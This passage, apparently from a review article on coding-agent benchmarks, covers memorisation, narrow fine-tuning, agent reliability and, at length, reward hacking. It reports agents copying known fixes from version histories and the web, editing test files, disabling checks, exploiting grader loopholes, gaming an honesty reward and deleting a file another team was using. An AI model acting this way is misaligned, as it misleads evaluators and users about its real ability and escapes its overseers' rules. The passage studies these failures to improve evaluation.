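| Order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell further, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

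Changing the names caused most of the drop in performance, mainly by making the bug harder for agents to find. Chen and colleagues broke down the actions of two models and found that over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project. In one Django task with the original names, the agent searched for a familiar name, found the faulty code at once and submitted a fix after 37 actions. With the names changed, it took 217 actions to submit the same fix.

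However, new names could hinder even an agent with no memory of the project. `QuerySet` hints at what the class does and `LedgerSuite` doesn't, so the change would also slow down a programmer who had never heard of Django. To check this, Chen and colleagues made all four alterations to the 110 new tasks. GPT-5.4 mini solved 17.3% both before and after. If unhelpful names were the whole explanation, its score should have fallen here too.

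That control is small, because the agent solved only 19 of the new tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, because it was measured across all 110 tasks. It rose by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. But both figures come from a single model, and the new tasks may involve projects that are easier to explore.

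Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, the agents may have lost their knowledge of Django rather than their memory of particular bugs. That knowledge helps anyone who works on Django but not the library, whose program is private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise questions whether results from SWE-bench Verified's few well-known projects carry over to private code.

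### A benchmark with no clear sign of copying

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) checked its own benchmark for memorised solutions and found no clear evidence of any. The benchmark has 284 tasks, in which agents answer questions about code, write tests or refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does). Experts wrote new instructions for every task, but the refactoring tasks come from changes that programmers had already made to public projects, so a model could have seen those reference solutions in training.

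For each successful run, they compared the set of lines the agent added, A, with the set of lines in the reference solution, B. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical solutions, so a model that recites the reference should produce many values near 1. For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11.

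In the refactoring tasks, agents share about half to two thirds of their added lines with the reference, more than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the figures. If two solutions have 100 lines each and share 68, they contain 132 different lines between them, so J is 0.52. An average of 0.51 therefore corresponds to about two thirds of the lines, and 0.35 to about half. This overlap isn't evidence of copying, because refactoring often moves existing code and 64% of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. Two programmers working independently would write many of the same lines. Tests leave more room for choice, so the low similarity there is better evidence that the models weren't reciting memorized code.

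An average can hide a few copied solutions, though, and comparing text doesn't detect other kinds of memorization. A model that has memorized which file to change can still write a fix that is worded differently from the original. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this sort of knowledge accounts for much of the benefit of familiarity.

The finding also applies only to these models on these tasks. When SWE Atlas appeared in May 2026, the SWE-bench tasks had been public for more than two years. OpenAI found a case of recall in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Raghavendra and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

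### What models lost after training on bug fixes

Fresh tasks in the same format can rule out memorisation, but they can't show whether a model has learned anything beyond the format. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this on seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned for SWE-bench. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, here mostly records of agents fixing bugs.

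Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so Shibaev and colleagues built three new tests from Django's code, each with 359 methods (functions that belong to a class). The model had to write a method from a description, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one after seeing the error report, all without a harness. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed from that of the model it was built on.

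| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
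| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, which is surprising because repair is the test most like fixing bugs. Six got slightly better at writing whole methods, though. Each model had only one attempt per task, so changes of a point or two mean little.

Across the 7,539 pairs of answers from the three Django tests, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM account for nearly nine tenths of the net loss in the table, while the other five models lost about 1.6 points on average. The evidence that bug-fixing practice failed to help on these tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did general harm.

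### Lost ability or a changed style of answer

A model may fail one of these tests because it can no longer write the method, or because it wraps a correct method in text that the grader can't parse. Shibaev and colleagues found that formatting or parsing errors caused 47.2% of the cases where the original model succeeded and the fine-tuned one failed. They call the rest essential mistakes, such as code that ran but gave wrong results. This group also includes syntax errors, some of which may be formatting problems, since a stray symbol can cause one.

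SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its answers in the markup it had used as an agent. To test whether it could still write the methods, Shibaev and colleagues ran it in a harness like the one it had learned to use and gave it ten steps for each method.

| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct in the harness, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
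| Original 32B model | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

The small fine-tuned model solved about four times as many tasks in the harness as it did when asked directly, so it had kept at least part of its ability. It still did far worse than the original model did without a harness. The ten-step limit may explain this, because SWE-agent-LM-32B rose from 39.6% to 63.5% when it had 75 steps. Shibaev and colleagues did not give the small model more steps, so it is unknown how much ability it lost.

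The large model kept its old ability and also learned to use the harness. This is an improvement for a team that uses the same harness, but it doesn't make the model a better programmer in general. When asked directly, the model scores 66.6%, only 2.5 points above the original.

Shibaev and colleagues conclude that a model's size determines whether it overfits to the format in this way. The two SWE-agent models support this, as both learned from the same collection of tasks and only the small one collapsed. But the training examples must matter too, because OpenHands LM also has 32 billion parameters and lost 33 points on repair, while R2EGym-7B is small and got slightly better at writing methods.

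Shibaev and colleagues saw the same narrowness when they fine-tuned two models on the Django tests themselves, one kind of test at a time. Every model improved on the kind of test it was trained on. On the other kinds, scores rose in 5 of 18 comparisons and fell in 13. Training the small model to finish half-written methods raised its score on that test from 51.0% to 64.1%, but its score for writing whole methods fell from 52.9% to 19.8%. Shibaev and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the output format, as the model had been trained to supply only the missing half.

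A formatting error may be easy to fix, but the user still gets code that doesn't run. Developers who fine-tune a model can easily detect the problem by giving it a few tasks that require a different kind of answer.

### Training that helped on other benchmarks

A common reply is that realistic exercises teach general skills, even if they resemble a benchmark. The most detailed evidence comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned more reward. Experts wrote 1,700 tasks for the training, of which 1,000 involve changing a software project and 700 involve using the command line.

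The reward for each attempt was

R = (share of the new requirements' checks passed) × (1 if no existing feature broke, otherwise 0).

An agent that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, but one that passed all 12 and broke an existing feature earned nothing. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing features, so the reward there was just the fraction of checks passed. Partial credit helps on hard tasks because the model can learn from the better of several failed attempts.

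| Benchmark | Before | After | How it differs from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE (unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview) | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | New harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Harder tasks |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | New harness; work that takes hours |

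Mehta and colleagues collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 and SWE-Marathon came out, so the training tasks can't have included tasks from those benchmarks. The model also improved in two unfamiliar harnesses, which suggests that it learned more than how to use one set of tools.

Mehta and colleagues compared runs of the same task before and after training. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task, default values had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The original model built a solution for unnamed functions and tested only those. After training, the model started from the named example in the instructions and then tried many other forms. But Mehta and colleagues mostly read tasks that the model had newly solved, so their examples don't show how often its habits changed.

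There are other reasons for caution. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. Each score for the trained model comes from a single run, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon amounts to four more tasks solved out of 20. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, was not statistically significant on its own.

Other studies from 2026 also report transfer. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on artificial exercises such as finding a function or tracing what a piece of code depends on. The exercises included no tasks from the three test benchmarks, yet the agents' scores rose on all of them: by 5.1 points on Commit-0 Lite, 7.9 on SWT-Bench Verified and 25.4 on SWE-bench Verified. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that a model trained mainly on Python also improved at fixing bugs in other programming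 languages.

Some studies test whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that training on software work improved a model's answers to science questions. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), similar training improved mathematics scores but hardly changed results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 61.4% to 90.5%. Part of that gain may come from learning how to answer, because the comparison was with a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Mehta and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which training on office tasks without any programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%, a gain that learning the benchmark's format could hardly explain.

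These results don't contradict those of Shibaev and colleagues, because the tests were different. Mehta and colleagues tested Kimi only as an agent that writes code, which is also how it was trained. Shibaev and colleagues removed the harness and asked for a direct answer. Training could make a model better at many kinds of agent work and worse at answering directly.

The training methods differed too. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning generalise to new variants of a task, while models trained to imitate examples memorise. DeepSWE-Preview fits this pattern, since its developers used only reinforcement learning and it is the only model in the table that improved on all three Django tests. But it started from a different original model, and Kimi is more than 30 times larger than any model in the table, so the training method may not explain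 the difference in results. Running the trained Kimi on the Django tests, with and without a harness, would at least show whether the training that improved it as an agent made its direct answers worse.

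## Passing a test without doing the task

Rewarding a model for passing tests can make it a better programmer, but it can also teach the model to pass without doing the task. In the library task, an agent might copy the official repair, cancel the late fee only for the book and date in a test it can see, or change the tests so that they always pass. Only the copied repair would fix the bug, and an agent can't copy a repair for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The agent takes these shortcuts during the run, whereas a memorised answer comes from the model's training data.

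An agent may pass a test without doing the task even if its developers never tried to climb a leaderboard. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes models cheating on cybersecurity evaluations, though the institute had not prompted any of them to cheat.

### Code that fits only the visible tests

Bug reports rarely come with a test, so some harnesses have a model write one and then revise the repair until it passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how often such repairs are wrong. For 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one existing system wrote a repair and another wrote a test. If the repair failed that test, a loop showed the model the test and the error messages and let it change the repair or the test, up to 15 times. The model could not see the official tests.

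| Model and stage | Repairs that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the loop | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the loop | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before the loop | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after the loop | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

In one Django task, an admin page displayed JSON data in the wrong notation. The generated test checked only one simple value, and the revised repair passed. The official tests also include a value that has no valid JSON form, which the page should display unchanged. The repair displayed the placeholder for an empty field instead.

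With Claude, the loop made 22 more repairs pass their generated tests, but 14 of them failed the official tests. One of the other eight was already correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other correct repairs, so the net gain was five correct repairs. Hiding the generated test and the error messages from Claude helped little. Only 14 more repairs then passed their generated tests, and eight of those failed the official ones.

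The loop in this experiment used a weak test as its target, and nobody trained a model or told it to cheat. Many of the failures may be ordinary mistakes, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate bad repairs from bad generated tests. Some of the repairs counted as failures may be correct, since OpenAI found official tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct code.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for more blatant cases in its own logs in late 2025. It used an LLM judge to find repairs that passed the official tests but would clearly not work in the real project, and people reviewed each case. It found five from o4-mini in 498 tasks and none from several other models, including GPT-5. In one, the bug report described a failing internal check, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the cause.

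The problem may be more common in other kinds of programming. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, which tests models on making software faster, were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. Adding more held-out tests may not be the best remedy. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), an LLM judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and held-out tests added little.

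### Answers found during the run

CAISI also searched its logs for agents that had looked up the answer, which it calls "solution contamination". This can happen even when the answer was published after the model was trained. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful lookups by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice used a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. The agents had internet access because many tasks require them to install software.

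These numbers are small, but they cover only models from 2025 and only the successful lookups that CAISI detected. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit that found 16 cases of cheating among 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). The paper's own definition of cheating is broader and includes failed attempts and any search that names the exercise.

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reports much higher rates for newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing the grades. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access except to sites agents use to install software.

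| Model and benchmark | Open conditions | Restricted conditions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The restrictions also change the ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points under open conditions and trails it by 4.5 under restricted ones.

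This measurement comes from a vendor, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which is unflattering to the company. The size of the drop depends on the prompt, because agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

### Interference with the grading

An agent can also exploit a weakness in the grader. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a particular security flaw, and the grader checks whether the server shows the expected effect. CAISI found that five models had sometimes produced the effect without using the flaw. Several models found loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests these tasks were badly protected.

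Most attempts at cheating in CAISI's logs failed. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited test files in eight tasks and several other models did so in one or two, but the grader restores the original files before running them. A simple precaution like this can stop cheating from working without making the agent less likely to try it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that benchmark builders should plan from the start for attempts to pass a test without doing the task, as they would for any other security threat. They drew up a checklist from eight recurring flaws and built BenchJack, a system in which coding agents search a benchmark for weaknesses. *Every Model Cheats* reports that researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by interfering with the tests.

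### How training can strengthen a shortcut

If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the tests, a shortcut that passes them earns as much as honest work. Let s be the share of attempts that use the shortcut, a the shortcut's success rate and h the success rate of honest work. The share of rewarded attempts that used the shortcut is then

s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)h).

The risk that training will reinforce a shortcut is greatest on tasks the model can seldom do honestly. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 2% of its attempts, and the shortcut works 90% of the time. On a hard exercise, where honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the shortcut accounts for 27% of the rewarded attempts. If the model then uses the shortcut in 27% of its next attempts, it will account for 87% of the rewarded attempts in that round. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction.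 On an easy exercise, where honest work also succeeds 90% of the time, the shortcut's share stays at 2%.

Poolside, a developer of coding models, saw a sudden rise of this kind during a reinforcement-learning run. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that the Laguna M.1 model "leapt 20%" over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%. They don't give the starting score, which would be about 44% if they mean percentage points, or about 53% if they mean a relative increase.

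The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such rise. They read the runs and found that the model was copying official fixes from version histories left in the task environments. The team removed the histories, but agents then looked for the fixes on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. After the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and software collections. Blocking GitHub also made it harder for agents to install software and to read other projects' code for legitimate reasons.

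Telling models not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it. Adams and colleagues are therefore developing LLM judges to recognise known kinds of cheating, and they still read samples of runs to find new kinds. They also want training to penalise models for how they got an answer, not just reward the result.

Penalties may teach a model to avoid detection, says Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, mentions a case in which agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic undid that training run.

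*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports some evidence that training a model on mild reward hacking leads to reward hacking in other contexts. This would explain how a model could cheat on a benchmark that its developers never used in training. But stronger agents are better at finding ways to cheat, so a rise in cheating between generations of models doesn't prove that training rewards caused it.

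### How to count a run that cheated

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few grades can greatly change an estimate in this range.

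In Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 scores about 32% on SWE-bench Pro if every successful run that retrieved the repair counts as a failure, and 87% if they all count as successes. The restricted rerun gave 73%, so the first score is too low and the second too high. The agent could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Excluding the retrieved successes altogether gives 71%, which is close to the rerun, but this method would give far too high a score if the agent had looked up repairs mainly for tasks it couldn't solve itself.

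Rerunning the agent with the shortcut removed is therefore the best way to find out what it can do, although Cursor's restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, which may have lowered the score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) builds a similar comparison into its machine-learning tasks. It plants a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much the agent relied on the shortcut.

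### Why two measures of cheating disagree

*CheatBench* measures how often agents try to cheat when they have the opportunity. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is acceptable, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating. In most of the tasks, a failed attempt can count too. The overall rate is the average across ten categories. The sycophancy category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

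Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

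| Model | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The Gray Swan rates come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Opus does best on both measures, but the order of Grok and Gemini is reversed between them.

The rates probably differ partly because some tasks state the rules more clearly than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, describes cheating there as crossing "a declared line". *CheatBench* often leaves the rule implicit, for example by presenting the task as a job interview. Phan and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reminder.

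| Model | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |

The harness also affects the rate. Excluding the sycophancy category, Muse Spark's average rate was 41.6% in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general one. A comparison between the two benchmarks therefore can't separate the model's behaviour from the rules, tasks and harness.

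### What the low rates show

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. Comparing this with GPT-6 Astra's 47% on *CheatBench* doesn't show that OpenAI nearly eliminated cheating, because the models are different versions and the older one also had a low rate on *CheatBench* when it received a reminder. The sample is also small. With five runs per scenario, 0.8% is one run in 125, and a true rate of 4% would be plausible even if all the runs were independent.

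An average can also hide a high rate of cheating in one category. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of *CheatBench*'s ten categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

Agents may cheat less just because they can do more of the tasks honestly. In the Beam results, the model never left the permitted area in five runs of a hacking exercise it could solve within the rules. When it could succeed only by leaving that area, it left in four of five runs. A more capable model could therefore have a lower cheating rate on the same scenarios and still cheat on harder ones.

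A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. On *CheatBench*, though, agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the others. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't cover agents that suspect a test without saying so.

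The low rates still show that giving a capable model tools does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and some other models cheat in more than half of their runs on the same scenarios.

### When a shortcut is a legitimate solution

Programmers often look things up, and an agent that finds a published solution may be giving its user exactly what they want. Evaluators who provide unrestricted internet access can hardly object when an agent uses it. Adams and colleagues describe a graphics task in which an agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it. They write that this "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

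Instructions can also make a shortcut look acceptable. In a chess test, the original prompt said the evaluators wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do on its own. GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in 90% of 20 runs. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to "other players", it used an engine in 15% of runs.

The usual reply is that agents often know what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models use cheating strategies they disavow when asked. In a protein-design task on *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step. Phan and colleagues add that a job interviewer can expect independent work without listing every forbidden action.

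But even an agent that broke no rule may have a misleading score. CAISI objects to lookup because a programmer with a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. A benchmark of old bugs that allows lookup therefore overstates how well the agent will do on new ones. The graphics example is different, because someone doing the task for real could also use the similar program. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when the aim is to test how well an agent uses a project's surroundings, and asks evaluators to state the conditions with the score.

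Adams and colleagues favour an explicit rule, because it is fair to penalise an agent for breaking a rule it was given. The rule also changes what the test measures, since users don't always think to forbid shortcuts. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate with a reminder is the better guide if a company always states the rule; otherwise, the rate without one is. A company using Gemini 3.8 Flash would need to close off the shortcuts, because telling the model to do its own work did not help.

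## Whether benchmark gains show up in real work

An agent that never cheats can still be less useful than its score suggests. In the library example, the programmer rejects the tangled repair even though it passes every test. A test that ignores readability will overrate even the first agent tried on it, so this gap between score and usefulness is not in itself a sign of overfitting. How the gap changes as scores rise is more telling. If it stays constant, the test measures something narrower than usefulness, but a higher score still means a more useful agent. If it widens, the newest gains in score add less usefulness than the earlier ones did, as overfitting predicts.

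Whether benchmark gains seem to show up in real work can depend on how people measure the gap between an agent's benchmark score and the share of tasks where a programmer accepts its repair. Suppose the programmer always accepts half of the repairs that pass the tests. When the agent's score rises from 40% to 80%, the share of all tasks with an acceptable repair rises from 20% to 40%. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, although she is as likely to accept a passing repair as before. A fall in the share of passing repairs that she accepts would be a better sign of overfitting, but it could have other causes. A stronger agent passes harder tasks, where a clean repair may be more difficult to write, and the programmer may become stricter after reading hundreds of tangled repairs.

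### Repairs that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five models. These are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and account for 95 of its 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for improvements, and gave their main reason.

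METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It also removed debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents. But the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks and knew only that the changes had passed a grader.

Reviewers can disagree about good code too, so as a baseline METR had the maintainers review 47 of the official human-written repairs, which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

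On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points below without the adjustment. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 repairs. The true baseline could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points, still large even at the low end.

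METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes from 27 tasks, and METR found only one task in which the grader had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that unfair tests are more common. If so, maintainers would accept some of the failed changes, and the gap would be smaller.

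The evidence that the gap widened is much weaker. The test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not set a record on the benchmark, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed on scikit-learn's tasks.

Even the 9.6 points a year may not mean that passing changes got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing changes in the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. The five models passed about 56% on average and the gap was 24 points, so the adjusted acceptance rate was about 57% of the test score. If that proportion had been the same for every model, the gap would have grown from about 14 points to 29 in the 15 months between those two releases, or by about 12 points a year. METR measured slightly less, so its results fit a test that misses problems in a constant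 share of passing changes at least as well as they fit growing overfitting.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes mostly support this reading. They could reject a change for failing to fix the bug, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, meaning that the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to passing them with code quality as the only objection. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The step from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, since the higher test score came with more changes that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

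METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually receives comments and revises. Better prompts might also have conveyed the projects' standards. The study shows that a score of 60% is a misleading estimate of the share of real bug reports an agent can resolve unaided, at least for models of that period.

### Accuracy and reliability

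Acceptance by a maintainer concerns a single piece of work. A company that runs an agent unattended also needs to know whether it will behave the same way tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task have similar results, actions and costs.
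- **Robustness:** how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For example, an agent that passes a task in a fraction p of its runs has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. Passing four of five runs gives 0.36. Passing all five gives 1, but so does failing all five, so an incapable agent can be perfectly consistent. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

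They tested 15 models released over 24 months on tasks from two benchmarks. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding those with known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on searching the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, altered data formats and made some tool calls fail.

Accuracy rose much more than reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results over the two benchmarks, and these five agents show the range of those results.

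| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The most accurate agent succeeds almost five times as often as the least accurate one, but its consistency is only 0.05 higher. Most of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which partly measures accuracy. The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports a confidence of 1 therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy, and its score rises if it succeeds more often.

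The two scales are hard to compare, though. The weakest agent already scored 0.92 on robustness, which left little room for improvement. The choice of measures also matters, because a third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which an auditor may care about but a customer probably doesn't.

Newer models estimate their average success rate better and break fewer rules. On τ-bench, but not GAIA, they also got better at recognizing which tasks they had failed. According to Princeton University, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These results replace those of an earlier version, which scored any task with mixed outcomes as zero for consistency and let agents access some of GAIA's answers.

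None of this is direct evidence of overfitting. Rabanser and colleagues measured accuracy and reliability on the same tasks, and an agent could become more capable without becoming more reliable even if nobody had tuned it to a benchmark. Their results show that accuracy is a narrow measure, and this matters most when nobody reviews the agent's work.

### Paid work at a professional standard

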